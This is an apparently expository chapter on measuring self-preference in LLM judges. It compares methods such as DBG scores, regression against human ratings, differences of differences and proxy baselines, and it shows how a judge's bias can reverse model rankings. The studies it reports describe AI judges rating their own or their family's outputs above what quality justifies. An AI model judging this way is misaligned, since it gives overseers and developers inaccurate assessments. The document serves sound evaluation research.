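Subtracting the gold judges' win rate can change whether a model appears to favour itself. On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a 52.3% win rate against those of Llama-3.1-70B. Llama, judging the same pairs, gave Qwen's answers 50.0%. The gold judges gave them 54.5%, so if anything Qwen underrated its own answers, even though it scored them higher than Llama did.

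A DBG score depends on the opponent as well as on the bias. With b = 0.4, the score is 9.9 points when the two answers are equally good (δ = 0), but only 1.5 points when the judge's answer is far better (δ = 3), because the judge would nearly always have picked its own answer even without the bias. DBG scores are therefore comparable between models only if the contests were about equally close.

The gold judgments also contain errors. Chen, Wang and colleagues had people compare 100 pairs of answers by two Llama models. The larger model won 66% of the comparisons according to the gold judges and 63% according to the people, but the two sets of verdicts matched on only 74 of the 100 pairs. Independent verdicts with the same win rates would match on about 54. A DBG score of two or three points could easily come from the gold judges' own preferences.

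Incompetence is a bigger problem. The largest score in the study, 41.7%, came from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a tiny model judging its own answers against those of Llama-3.1-70B. The 14-billion-parameter model in the same series scored 2.1%. Chen, Wang and colleagues interpret this as larger models showing less self-preference. But a judge that guesses will pick its own answers about half the time, however bad they are. If the gold judges gave the tiny model a win rate of 8%, guessing alone would produce a DBG score of about 42%. The researchers themselves suggest that larger models may score lower because they judge more accurately, which is a difference in skill.

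### A regression with human scores

Direct scores have the further problem that judges differ in generosity. If a judge scores everything half a point higher than people do, it will also score its own outputs half a point higher, and comparing its self-scores with human scores would make it look biased. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, deal with quality and generosity together by fitting a regression:

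**judge's score = α + δ + β × human score + γ × own + λ × family + η + error**

Here α is a common starting level, δ is the judge's general generosity (not the quality difference of the previous formula), and β is how closely its scores follow human ones. The term "own" is 1 when the judge wrote the output and 0 otherwise, so γ is the self-preference. "Family" is 1 when a different model from the same family wrote it, so λ is the family bias. The last term, η, adjusts for differences between the qualities that the judges scored, such as completeness and conciseness. With β = 0.8, γ = 0.25 and the other terms at zero, an output that people score at 0.5 would get 0.4 if another model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge did.

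Nine models each responded to 596 prompts, and all nine then scored the 5,364 responses on six qualities. Three trained people scored the same responses. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated their own outputs higher than the human scores could explain, and the GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their own families. Llama 3 8B underrated its own outputs, mainly on faithfulness to the source text. The effects were small, but so were the differences between the models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed by around 0.02, about the same size as the self-preference, on a scale where most averages lay between 0.90 and 1.

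The estimates held up when Spiliopoulou and colleagues adjusted for length, dropped the two weakest models, used other forms of regression, or replaced the human scores with those of LLM judges from other families. They depend more heavily on the reference scores being good. If human scores are noisy, the regression only partly corrects for quality, and some of a strong model's real advantage ends up in γ. All three raters gave the same score 81% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, averaged only 0.28, where 1 is perfect. (Alpha tends to be low when nearly all scores are high, as they were here.)

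The regression also assumes that, apart from self-preference, judges and people favour the same kinds of answers. If a model scores bulleted answers higher than people do, and also writes them, γ will include that difference. This can reasonably be called self-preference, since it favours the model's own work, but it would also favour anyone who wrote the same way. If a judge misses more errors in its own work than in others' because it lacks the relevant knowledge, the missed errors also raise γ.

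### The difference of differences

Many benchmarks have several LLM judges and no human scores. On these benchmarks, the other judges' scores can serve as the reference. A judge's self-preference is estimated as the gap between the score it gives itself and the average score it gives the other models, minus the same gap in the other judges' scores.

Suppose, with invented scores, that a judge gives itself 8.4 and the other models 7.2 on average. The gap is 1.2. Its peers give it 8.0 and the others 7.6, a gap of 0.4. The peers agree that this model is better than average, which explains 0.4 of the 1.2, and the excess is

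**(8.4 − 7.2) − (8.0 − 7.6) = 0.8**

If a judge added a point to every score, the result would not change, because the extra point cancels in the first bracket. Brueckner and colleagues used this measure in K-Bench and found an excess of 0.83 for gpt-5.6-sol.

Subtracting cancels out a judge's overall generosity, but not a difference in how widely judges spread their scores. If the judge in the example used twice as much of the scale as its peers, it would turn their gap of 0.4 into 0.8 without favouring any model, and half of the apparent excess would come from that wider spread. Converting each judge's scores to a common spread before subtracting reduces this problem.

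Ansari and colleagues avoid this problem by using ranks. Their main measure is the average rank that the other judges give an answer minus the rank that its own model gives it. An answer that the other judges place fourth on average and its own model places second has a bias of +2 positions. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points less than the other judges did, on a five-point scale, but ranked them 2.22 positions higher. A comparison of raw scores would have classed Terra as biased against its own work, but it was evidently a strict judge that was less strict with itself.

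However, a model that other judges already rank near the top can't rank itself much higher. The published figures imply that the other judges placed Claude Opus 5 at about 2.0 on average, so it could show a bias of about one position at most. Its measured bias was 0.97, well below GPT-5.6 Sol's 2.94, but the ranking may have left no room for a larger one.

The peers may also be biased. If one of them is also being scored and inflates its own result, it raises the peers' average for "the others" and makes the first judge look more biased than it is. With two peers and eight other models, a peer that overrates itself by a full point adds only 1/16 of a point to the excess, but the effect is larger with fewer models. *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of AI companions with three judges, therefore measures family bias against a neutral group of models that share a family with none of the judges.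 For each conversation, it subtracts the average of the other judges' scores from the judge's score. It then averages these differences for the judge's own family and for the neutral group, and subtracts one average from the other. Comparing scores for the same conversation also keeps its difficulty from affecting the result.

A difference of differences shows whether a judge rates its own work more highly than its peers do, after accounting for how its ratings of other models' work differ from theirs, but it doesn't show why. The judge may favour its own work, disagree with its peers about what good work looks like, or lack the knowledge to spot errors that they can see.

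### The Evaluator Quality Baseline

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a test to separate favouritism from incompetence. It starts from pairwise choices with reference labels. Let Acc be the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is the better one. Two further quantities describe how the judge votes:

- **ILSP** (illegitimate self-preference) is the average probability that the judge picks its own answer when that answer is worse. It is nearly the same as the harmful rate of Chen, Wei and colleagues, but uses the model's probabilities where they count verdicts.
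- **LSP** (legitimate self-preference) is the average probability that the judge picks its own answer when that answer is better.

The judge votes for itself at an overall rate of Acc × LSP + (1 − Acc) × ILSP. It deserves to win at the rate Acc. Subtracting the second from the first gives

**Bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP)**

The first term is the credit the judge gives its own answers when they are worse, and the second is the credit it withholds when they are better. With Acc = 0.7, ILSP = 0.4 and LSP = 0.9, the terms are 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. The net bias is 0.05, so the judge picks its own answer 75% of the time, although that answer is better only 70% of the time. If LSP were 0.83, the net bias would be practically zero, but the judge would still pick its own answer in 40% of the cases where it was worse. A small net bias can therefore hide a lot of harmful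 self-preference, which is why Roytburg and colleagues concentrate on ILSP.

ILSP alone still includes incompetence. To remove it, the researchers looked for another model that had also answered the question wrong. Suppose that on the puzzle about coloured balls, whose answer is 1/3, the judge answered 1/5, an opponent answered 1/3 and a third model answered 1/4. The judge first compares its own 1/5 with the opponent's 1/3, then compares the third model's 1/4, called the proxy, with the same 1/3. Self-preference can't influence the second comparison because it doesn't include the judge's own answer, but the question is just as difficult. If incompetence is the only cause of its errors, the judge should vote for the two wrong answers about equally often.

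For each question, the excess is the probability that the judge votes for its own wrong answer minus the probability that it votes for the proxy. If several models failed the question, the researchers averaged over their answers. They also ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results. A paired t-test then divides the mean excess by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the excesses divided by √N, where N is the number of excesses. Only a mean excess clearly above zero counts as evidence of self-preference. Pairing the two comparisons by question keeps differences in difficulty from being mistaken for self-preference.

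### How much was left

Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies, including both by Chen and colleagues, with this baseline added. The repeated studies covered 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 evaluation pairs. On average, the votes for proxies equaled 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500, the apparent bias vanished. It picked its own wrong answers 32.9% of the time, but the excess was −4.7%, which means that it picked other models' wrong answers slightly more often. Qwen2.5-72B went from 54.1% to 20.0%, so a substantial preference for its own errors remained. (The 54.1% is well below the 86% of Chen, Wei and colleagues for the same model and dataset. Averaging probabilities instead of counting verdicts may explain part of the difference.)

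*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* describes its headline figure of 89.6% inconsistently. In the body and conclusion, it is the share of measured self-preference that the baseline accounts for. The abstract applies it to the findings that remain statistically significant, and a plain-language summary on the conference page describes it as a share of reported instances. The main results table supports the version in the body. The table covers 54 combinations of model and dataset, and the unweighted average of the percentage reductions is 89.6% across the 50 that don't involve news summaries.

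This figure is an average of percentages, not a share of a total. Reductions above 100%, which occurred when a judge preferred other models' wrong answers to its own, pull the average up. Counting each of them as exactly 100% would lower it to about 85%. In 28 of the 54 combinations, the excess was still positive and statistically significant, so the result doesn't mean that nine judges in ten are unbiased.

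Some figures in the text also differ from those in the table. In the text, five of eleven models had no excess on MATH-500, but the table shows seven. For Llama-3.1-8B on AlpacaEval, the text gives a fall from 49% to 3.2%, while the table shows 39.1% to 6.8%. The figures used here come from the table.

The baseline changed the relation between size and bias. This can be seen in the Qwen2.5 series:

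| Qwen2.5 model | AlpacaEval: votes for own worse answers | AlpacaEval: excess over proxies | MMLU: votes for own wrong answers | MMLU: excess over proxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 | – | – |
| 1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 | – | – |
| 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 | 53.9% | 2.8 |
| 7B | 37.6% | 4.9 | 52.8% | 10.3 |
| 14B | 24.9% | 9.2 | 60.0% | 12.9 |
| 32B | 22.3% | 11.9 | 67.6% | 17.1 |
| 72B | – | – | 62.0% | 19.3 |

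On AlpacaEval, the smallest model voted for its own worse answers half the time and for other models' worse answers equally often, as a guessing judge would. Chen, Wang and colleagues gave this model a DBG score of 41.7%. The larger models voted for their own worse answers less often, but the share of those votes that depended on who had written the answer grew with model size. The baseline points to favouritism mainly in the larger models, whereas a developer who relied on the DBG scores would have trusted those models and worried about the small ones.

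### Whether reasoning first removes the bias

Chen, Wei and colleagues also tested a remedy: having the judge write out its reasoning (a chain of thought) before giving its verdict. The harmful rate fell on MATH-500 and MMLU for all the models they tested, and fell further for models trained to reason at length. But a judge that reasons first may catch more errors of every kind, which would lower its harmful rate even if its favouritism stayed the same.

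Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with the baseline, using five judges on three datasets, and found little consistent benefit from reasoning. Their figures are somewhat more favourable than this summary, since the excess over proxies was lower with reasoning in 11 of the 15 combinations, including all five on MMLU. The text reports a rise on MMLU, which matches the raw harmful rates, where four of the five went up, but not the excess over proxies.

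The exceptions were mostly in mathematics, and some were large. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-14B's excess rose from −2.8% to 18.4%, and the 7B model's rose from 9.4% to 18.9%. The two sets of results also contain very different numbers of wrong answers (70 against 785 for Qwen2.5-14B on MMLU), so they don't cover exactly the same cases. Asking for reasoning is worth trying, but a lower harmful rate afterwards doesn't prove that self-preference has gone.

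### Limits of the baseline

The test needs wrong answers, and strong models produce few of them. The 20.0% excess for Qwen2.5-72B on MATH-500 is based on a sample of 20. The published p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about 10% to 30%, so the excess is probably real but its size is uncertain. It also varied with the opponent, from 5% against Mistral-7B to 39% against GPT-3.5-Turbo. A current frontier model would make even fewer mistakes on these problems, so testing one would require much harder questions.

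N is large on open-ended tasks, but it may overstate the amount of independent data. The table lists 1,476 worse answers for Qwen2.5-0.5B against a single opponent on AlpacaEval, although Chen, Wang and colleagues sampled only 500 prompts. Prompts therefore seem to be counted more than once, presumably once for each proxy. Repeated measurements of the same prompt aren't independent, and treating them as independent makes p-values too small. Also, with 54 separate tests at the 5% level, two or three would come out significant by chance.

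Two wrong answers may be wrong in different ways. In the puzzle, the judge would get 1/5 again if it checked its own answer, but it might detect a mistake in the third model's 1/4. It would then prefer its own answer because of a gap in its knowledge, and the test would count this as self-preference. To test for this, Roytburg and colleagues kept only proxies with the same wrong final answer as the judge. Averaged over the three datasets with known answers, the excess stayed at about 12 points for Qwen2.5-32B and fell from 13 to 8 for Qwen2.5-72B. A preference for their own final answers therefore can't explain all of the excess in these two models. Some of the rest may arise because a judge is more likely to accept its own line of reasoning.

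Matching is harder still on subjective tasks, where the reference labels come from other LLMs and "worse" means only worse than the opponent's output. The test treats a summary that is slightly worse than the opponent's the same as one that is much worse. This seems to have affected the results on news summaries. GPT-3.5-Turbo picked its own worse summaries about half the time but had an excess of around −20%, which implies that it picked the proxies' summaries about 70% of the time. The proxies came from newer models, so their summaries may have been better. The three gold judges on AlpacaEval agreed with one another fairly well (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was between 0.60 and 0.68), but models can agree because they share preferences.

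Roytburg and colleagues offer a second argument for incompetence, based on entropy, a measure of how uncertain a vote is. A judge was about as uncertain when its own wrong answer was in the pair as when a proxy replaced it. This is weak evidence, because entropy doesn't measure which answer the judge favours. If a judge votes for its own wrong answer with 60% probability, but for the proxy with only 40% when that takes its place, the entropy is the same in both cases even though the judge favours itself.

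The test also covers only the judge's worse answers. A judge may favour its own good answers too, for example by accepting 95% of them but only 85% of another model's equally good ones. The extra acceptances would be correct, so they would not count as harmful, but they would still raise the judge's position in a ranking. The same proxy method could measure this bias with pairs of equally correct answers.

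Most of the models in the study were from 2024 or earlier, including Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and GPT-4. The results show that studies without a baseline can greatly overstate self-preference, but the results don't show how large the bias is in newer models. The bias rose with model size in the Qwen2.5 series, which is a reason not to assume that it has disappeared.

### Why incompetence still inflates the score

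A judge with no excess over the proxies treats its own wrong answers like anyone else's wrong answers to the same questions. It can still score its own model too high, because a low true negative rate (TNR) raises the score in the pass-rate identity whatever its cause. Llama-3.1-8B showed no favouritism on MATH-500, but it still chose its own wrong answer over a correct one about a third of the time.

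Rankings can suffer as well, because the proxy test compares answers to the same questions, while in a benchmark each model fails on different ones. The invented evaluator in the previous section had a TNR of 35% for its own model and 55% for another, only because more of its own errors fell on questions it usually fails. If both models succeed half the time and the evaluator accepts 90% of correct answers from each, it reports

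**own model: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 77.5%**

**other model: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 67.5%**

The evaluator's own model has a ten-point lead that the quality of its answers doesn't justify. The proxy test would show no excess, because the evaluator is equally lenient with any model that fails the questions the evaluator can't solve. A difference of differences would show the full ten points, provided the peers' judgments were accurate.

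Correcting a published score therefore requires the evaluator's error rates on each model's outputs, whatever causes the errors. The proxy test is for deciding what to change. Hiding the author or rewriting the answers in a neutral style would not remove these ten points, because the evaluator would still not detect that the answers were wrong.

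## How large the bias is, and when it changes a ranking

Recent estimates of self-preference and family bias range from nothing measurable to about an eighth of the scoring scale. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* found no significant self-preference after controlling for quality. Four other studies give a size in points or standard deviations. In K-Bench, Brueckner and colleagues had three judges score nine models' work on scientific requests. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) studied judges of customer-service agents, and *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied judges of agents that handle complaints. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* tested yes/no criteria, including those of HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. A fifth study, *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad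 and colleagues, 2026), compared judges' pairwise choices with human preferences in seven languages.

The percentages below are shares of the distance between the lowest and highest possible scores.

| Study and task | Judge | Scoring format | Measure | Size | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brueckner and colleagues, scientific requests | gpt-5.6-sol, on itself | 0–10 score | Excess over the other judges' view | +0.83 (8%) | Puts itself first; the other judges put claude-opus-5 first |
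| Brueckner and colleagues, scientific requests | grok-4.5, on itself | 0–10 score | Excess over the other judges' view | +0.11 (1%) | None |
| Bodhwani and colleagues, customer service | Claude Opus 4.8, on Claude agents | 1–7 score | Excess over GPT-5.5's view | +0.75 (13%) | GPT agents still take the first three places |
| Ng and colleagues, complaints | Four judges, each on itself | 1–5 score | Standardised score minus the other judges' | 0.09 to 0.27 standard deviations (about 2–7%) | All four put GPT-5 first |
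| *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation*, HealthBench | GPT-5, on itself | Yes/no criteria | Deviation from a majority of five judges, adjusted for strictness | +4.6 out of 100 (5%) | None; it was already 8 points ahead |
| *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation*, HealthBench | Gemma 3 4B, on itself | Yes/no criteria | As above | +10.9 (11%) | Rises from tenth to fifth |
| *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation*, HealthBench | Ten other judges, each on itself | Yes/no criteria | As above | −2.1 to +2.6 | Two places at most |
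| Mikhailov and colleagues, everyday instructions | Twelve judges, on related models | Pairwise choice | Comparison with human preferences and unrelated judges | Found in 9 of 12 judge–model pairs | – |

All the K-Bench judges and three of the four customer-service judges are from 2026. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the only complaint-handling judge from 2026. The HealthBench judges are from 2025.

### Direct scores

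In K-Bench, gpt-5.6-sol's excess of 0.83 is about twice the 0.42 gap between first and second place in the combined ranking. The same model showed a large bias in the clinical study by Ansari and colleagues. But a model that both competes and judges doesn't always favour itself. grok-4.5 did both in K-Bench and ranked itself fifth of nine, and qwen3.8-max, the only judge that wasn't competing, also ranked grok-4.5 fifth.

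The figure of 0.83 may be too low. gpt-5.6-sol was the strictest of the three judges. It scored the other eight models between 0.37 and 1.82 points below the other judges' average, but its own work only 0.21 below. The weakest models were already near the bottom of the scale, where a strict judge has little room to mark them down, so including them makes gpt-5.6-sol look less strict than it was. On the four stronger models from other developers, it averaged 1.53 points below the other judges. Measured against those four, the bias is about 1.3 points for its own work and 1.1 for that of its sibling, gpt-5.6-luna.

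Some of this may come from stricter marking of overclaiming rather than from favouritism. gpt-5.6-sol disagreed with its peers most about claude-opus-5, which it scored 6.40 while they gave it 8.15 and 8.29. The panel disagreed most about scientific accuracy and honesty, the two qualities on which claude-opus-5 trailed gpt-5.6-sol by the most. The judges marked claude-opus-5 for overclaiming in 33% of their assessments and gpt-5.6-sol in 6%. A judge that penalises overclaiming more heavily than its peers would therefore mark down claude-opus-5 more than gpt-5.6-sol, even if it did not favour its own work.

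The customer-service study has a better reference, because success was determined mostly by software checks, such as whether the agent had made the right changes to a database. Bodhwani and colleagues tested 25 agents, built from 14 models by six developers, on retail and airline tasks with simulated customers. Two Claude models and two GPT models then scored the conversations from 1 to 7. Claude Opus 4.8 generally gave higher scores than GPT-5.5, and the gap was 0.75 points larger for Claude agents than for the others. The same comparison between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 gave 0.67 points.

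Bodhwani and colleagues attribute the 0.75 to Claude Opus 4.8 favouring its own family. The calculation itself shows only that two judges disagree, and the success rates suggest that GPT-5.5 contributed much of the disagreement. The most successful agent was a version of Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked it fourth and GPT-5.5 ranked it ninth. Both judges gave the first three places to the GPT agents, which came third, seventh and ninth by actual success. On this evidence, Claude Opus 4.8 underrated its most successful relative, and GPT-5.5 underrated it more. (The judges also scored service quality, so success isn't a perfect reference for their rankings.)

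Ng and colleagues had seven models respond to simulated customers complaining about a service failure. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B then scored, on a five-point scale, how each model had treated the customer, how it had run the process and whether the outcome was fair. Because the judges used the scale differently, the researchers expressed each score as the number of standard deviations above or below that judge's average. They then subtracted the average of the other three judges' standardised scores for the same conversation.

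Every judge gave its largest advantage to its own model. The advantage was 0.09 standard deviations for GPT-5, 0.15 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 0.19 for Qwen3-32B and 0.27 for Llama 3.3 70B, all statistically significant. Based on the published spread of scores, these are between 0.07 and 0.28 points. GPT-5 scored GPT-4o mini, which is from the same family, 0.12 standard deviations lower than the other judges did, which doesn't fit Ng and colleagues' description of the result as a preference for the judge's own family. The four judges agreed on the first four places and the last, and differed only on whether Llama 3.3 70B or Gemini 2.5 Flash came fifth.

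### Yes/no criteria

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation* tested whether breaking a judgment into yes/no questions, which leaves less room for taste, removes self-preference. It used 12 models, each of which both did the tasks and judged the results: Gemma 3, Llama 4 and Qwen 3 models of several sizes, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120B, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Two of its three benchmarks have criteria that software can check. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". LiveCodeBench has programming problems, and each of the 5,685 hidden tests became a criterion, so the judge had to decide whether a program would pass it.

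The bias is measured by the ratio from the previous section, which is how often a judge wrongly passes its own failures divided by how often it wrongly passes those of unrelated models. On IFEval, the ratio was above 1 for 11 of the 12 judges, but the difference was statistically significant for only two, Gemma 3 27B (1.08) and Qwen 3 235B (1.30). GPT-5 had a higher ratio, 1.47, but its confidence interval of 0.48 to 2.53 includes 1.

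The ratios were much larger on LiveCodeBench, at about 1.7 and 1.8 for the two Claude models, 6 for gpt-oss-120B and 20 for GPT-5. A ratio of 20 partly reflects how seldom GPT-5 wrongly passed other models' failed programs. It can't have passed more than 100% of its own failures, so it passed at most 5% of theirs. For example, a judge that passes 20% of its own failures and 1% of other models' failures has a ratio of 20. A judge that passes 20% and 10% has a ratio of only 2, although it is just as lenient with itself and is the worse judge overall.

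GPT-5's ratio could also be high because the mistakes left in a strong model's programs are hard for any judge to find. To test this, the study grouped programs by how accurately all 12 judges had assessed them and recalculated the ratio within each group. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the ratios would have fallen to about 1. GPT-5's ratio was still 14 and 15 in the two hardest groups and 7 in the next. Claude Sonnet 4.5's stayed between 1.3 and 2.8. gpt-oss-120B's fell to 1.1 in the hardest group, which is too close to 1 to count as a preference.

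This grouping removes the difficulty that judges share, but not any difficulty specific to GPT-5, which the proxy test by Roytburg and colleagues addresses.

A closer equivalent of that test uses HealthBench, which has 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 criteria written by people. The study compared GPT-5 with one other model at a time and kept only the criteria that both had failed. GPT-5 still wrongly passed its own answers 1.30 times as often as gpt-oss-120B's and 1.46 times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5's. This is good evidence that harder questions don't fully explain its preference for its own answers. However, HealthBench has no answer key for these outputs, so "failed" means that a majority of five other LLM judges judged that the answer didn't meet the criterion. GPT-5 may sometimes have been right to disagree with them.

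Another check on HealthBench compared each judge's own outputs only with those of unrelated models of similar quality. GPT-5's ratio fell from 1.54 to 1.38. Small preferences were less stable. Qwen 3 235B's ratio fell from 1.12 to 0.95 and Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 0.90 to 1.13, so whether these two judges appeared to favor their own outputs depended on the choice of comparison models.

The study also replaced each judge with a majority vote by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the largest Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio fell from 20.2 to 4.2 for GPT-5's programs and from 1.8 to 1.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's. On IFEval, none of the changes was statistically significant.

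The remaining 4.2 can't come from GPT-5's favouritism alone. GPT-5 had one vote in five, so whenever the committee wrongly passed its program, at least two judges from other families must have made the same mistake. Other judges evidently also found GPT-5's failures harder to catch than most. More generally, the judges tended to pass the same failures. On criteria that every actor had failed, the five judges agreed more often than chance would predict, and a majority vote can't remove errors that most of the judges share.

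Having the judge reason for longer made no clear difference to GPT-5's ratio on IFEval, which was 1.71 at low effort, 1.48 at medium and 1.60 at high, with wide margins of error. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ratio rose from 0.98 at the default setting to 1.56 at low effort and 1.63 at high, while accuracy rose from 84% to 92%. The ratio can rise even if the judge becomes less lenient with itself. For example, if a judge wrongly passed 10% of all failures at first, and later 4% of its own and 2.5% of other models', its ratio would rise from 1 to 1.6. Its absolute scores would be more accurate, although its errors would now favour its own model.

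### Why the estimates differ

Part of the variation comes from what the judge assesses. On HealthBench, self-preference was stronger for criteria about communication and emergency referrals than for criteria about following instructions. It was also stronger for negative criteria, which describe a fault and lower the actor's score when met. Mikhailov and colleagues found self-preference most often in judgments of overall quality and naturalness. Their human raters declared a tie in 95% of safety comparisons and 72% of truthfulness comparisons, so the evidence about those two qualities comes from far fewer clear human preferences.

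An objective criterion is not enough to keep the bias small if the judge can't easily check it. LiveCodeBench's tests have definite answers, yet they produced the largest ratios in the rubric study. A judge can check for a comma just by reading the text, but to predict a program's output it has to work through the logic. A model that got the logic wrong when writing the program may get it wrong again when judging it.

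The scoring format also affects the size of the bias. The rubric study compared formats on IFEval using nine of its judges, all except GPT-5 and the two Claude models. Self-preference was clearly worst in pairwise choices and about equal for yes/no criteria and direct scores. One likely reason is that judges recognise their own output more easily when it is directly beside a rival's. Judges also showed slightly more self-preference when they assessed each criterion in a separate prompt than when they assessed all of them together.

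Some differences in measured bias come from the reference rather than the judge. On HealthBench, gpt-oss-120B had a ratio of exactly 1.00, apparently no self-preference, when the reference was a majority vote that included its own. When the study removed gpt-oss-120B from that vote, or replaced the vote with one that excluded its whole model family, the ratio rose to between 1.26 and 1.30, even though the verdicts being tested were the same. Including a judge in its own reference hides part of its bias because some of its mistakes are then counted as correct.

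A judge's strictness is a poor predictor of how much it favours itself. Of the two K-Bench judges whose self-preference could be measured, the one that favoured itself more was also the benchmark's strictest judge. But in complaint handling, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B favoured themselves most and also gave the highest scores overall. Strictness has more effect on absolute scores. Of all K-Bench runs, gpt-5.6-sol judged 22% fully successful and qwen3.8-max judged 49% fully successful.

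### When a bias reverses a ranking

Suppose that a rival is truly ahead of the judge's own model by D points. Let B be the extra credit that the judge gives its own model, minus any extra credit it gives that rival. The judge puts its own model first when

**B > D**

If a panel averages the scores of k judges and only one of them is biased, the condition becomes B/k > D. If B is 0.9 points, the biased judge alone would overturn any true lead below 0.9, and a panel of three that includes it would overturn any true lead below 0.3.

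K-Bench meets this condition. The two other judges put claude-opus-5 about 0.1 points ahead of gpt-5.6-sol. Compared with those judges, gpt-5.6-sol marked claude-opus-5 down by 1.82 points and itself down by 0.21, so B is 1.61. A third of that is 0.54, which is enough to turn gpt-5.6-sol's deficit of about 0.1 into its lead of 0.42 in the combined ranking.

Correcting for the average excess of 0.83 would wrongly keep gpt-5.6-sol in first place. A third of that excess is 0.28, and subtracting it from the published lead would leave gpt-5.6-sol 0.14 points ahead. The average understates the bias between the two leading models because gpt-5.6-sol marked claude-opus-5 down more than any other model. Checking first place therefore requires the bias between those two models, not the judge's average excess over the whole field.

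Statistical significance doesn't rule out the bias either. The 95% confidence interval for gpt-5.6-sol's lead, 0.20 to 0.64, excludes a tie, but it accounts only for the uncertainty from sampling the tasks. Adding more tasks would narrow the interval without removing the bias.

In complaint handling, DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised its own score and GPT-5's by nearly the same amount, so its bias did not change their order. It gave itself an extra 0.15 standard deviations, or about 0.12 points, and GPT-5 an extra 0.13 standard deviations, a difference of only 0.02. The extra it gave itself would have been enough to reverse the order on its own, because GPT-5 led by only 0.08 points in the average of the four judges.

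On HealthBench, GPT-5 led the next model by 8 points in the reference scores, so its 4.6-point bonus did not change first place. Adding Gemma 3 4B's deviations as a judge to the reference scores, however, moves it from tenth to fifth and GPT-5 from first to fourth. Some of this shift may come from poor judging, since a weak judge scores all models more similarly, which helps weak models. But that should also have helped the two Llama models at the bottom of the ranking, and they gained less than 2 points each, while the two larger models in Gemma 3 4B's family gained 6 and 8.

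For accept-or-reject verdicts, the condition follows from the pass-rate identity. Suppose the judge has the same TPR for both models, but its TNR is lower by d for its own model. If p is its own model's true success rate, the judge's leniency adds (1 − p) × d to that model's reported pass rate. The judge also shrinks the rival's true lead, g, by the factor TPR + TNR − 1, where TNR is its rate for the rival. It therefore reverses the order when

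**(1 − p) × d > g × (TPR + TNR − 1)**

Suppose a judge has a TPR of 0.9 for both models, and a TNR of 0.7 for the rival but 0.5 for its own model. If its own model succeeds half the time, the left side is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and the factor on the right is 0.6, so the judge will put its own model ahead of any rival whose true lead is less than about 17 points. If its own model succeeds 90% of the time, there are few wrong outputs for the judge to pass by mistake, and the limit falls to about 3 points, which is still enough to matter when comparing strong models.

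A weaker judge makes the problem worse even if its favouritism stays the same, because it leaves less of the true lead for the bias to overcome. If the judge's TPR and TNR for the rival are both 0.6, the factor is only 0.2. The same difference of 0.2 in TNR could then hide a rival's true lead of almost 50 points over a model that succeeds half the time, so here the judge's competence matters as much as its favouritism.

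A high rank correlation can hide such reversals. If the top two of nine models swap places and the rest stay the same, the Spearman correlation (a comparison of two rankings, where 1 means identical) is still 0.98. With 25 models, it is 0.999. Bodhwani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between the rankings by Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and 0.94 between Claude Opus 4.8's ranking and actual success. They conclude that self-preference leaves the ranking intact, which is true of the broad order from poor agents to good ones.

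Rankings are much less reliable when agents have similar success rates. Claude Opus 4.8 put two agents in the wrong order only 0.9% of the time when their success rates differed by at least 10 percentage points, but 31% of the time when the gap was smaller. Among the 11 best agents, no judge's ranking had a statistically significant correlation with success. Family bias can't be the main reason, because GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 also got 30% and 39% of the close pairs wrong. Some of the apparent mistakes may come from error in the measured success rates, which were uncertain by 3 or 4 points for the stronger agents. Even so, a modest bias can easily decide which of two close agents ranks higher, because ordinary error already makes their order unreliable.

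The bias can matter even when the ranking is correct. If an agent needs an average score of 5 out of 7 to be deployed, one that deserves 4.3 would pass with an extra 0.75 points.

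## Finding the cause of a self-preference

A developer whose evaluator favours its own model's work needs to know why before changing anything. Hiding the author's name won't help if the evaluator is making the same mistake as the actor, and switching to another evaluator is unnecessary if a fresh conversation would solve the problem. Researchers have proposed five main causes, several of which can operate at once. The evaluator may recognise its own text, find the wording familiar, repeat the actor's mistakes, react to a statement of who wrote the work, or score work more leniently when it appears in the evaluator's own earlier turns.

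Looking for the cause of a self-preference makes sense only if the judge has one. Roytburg and colleagues repeated an earlier study of whether rewording an answer removes self-preference. Using the same reading-comprehension questions, they compared how often each judge voted for its own wrong answers and for other models' wrong answers. Two of the three judges, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, voted for their own wrong answers 6 to 8 points less often. Rewording might still change how those two judges vote, but not by removing a self-preference, because they showed none.

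### Recognising its own text

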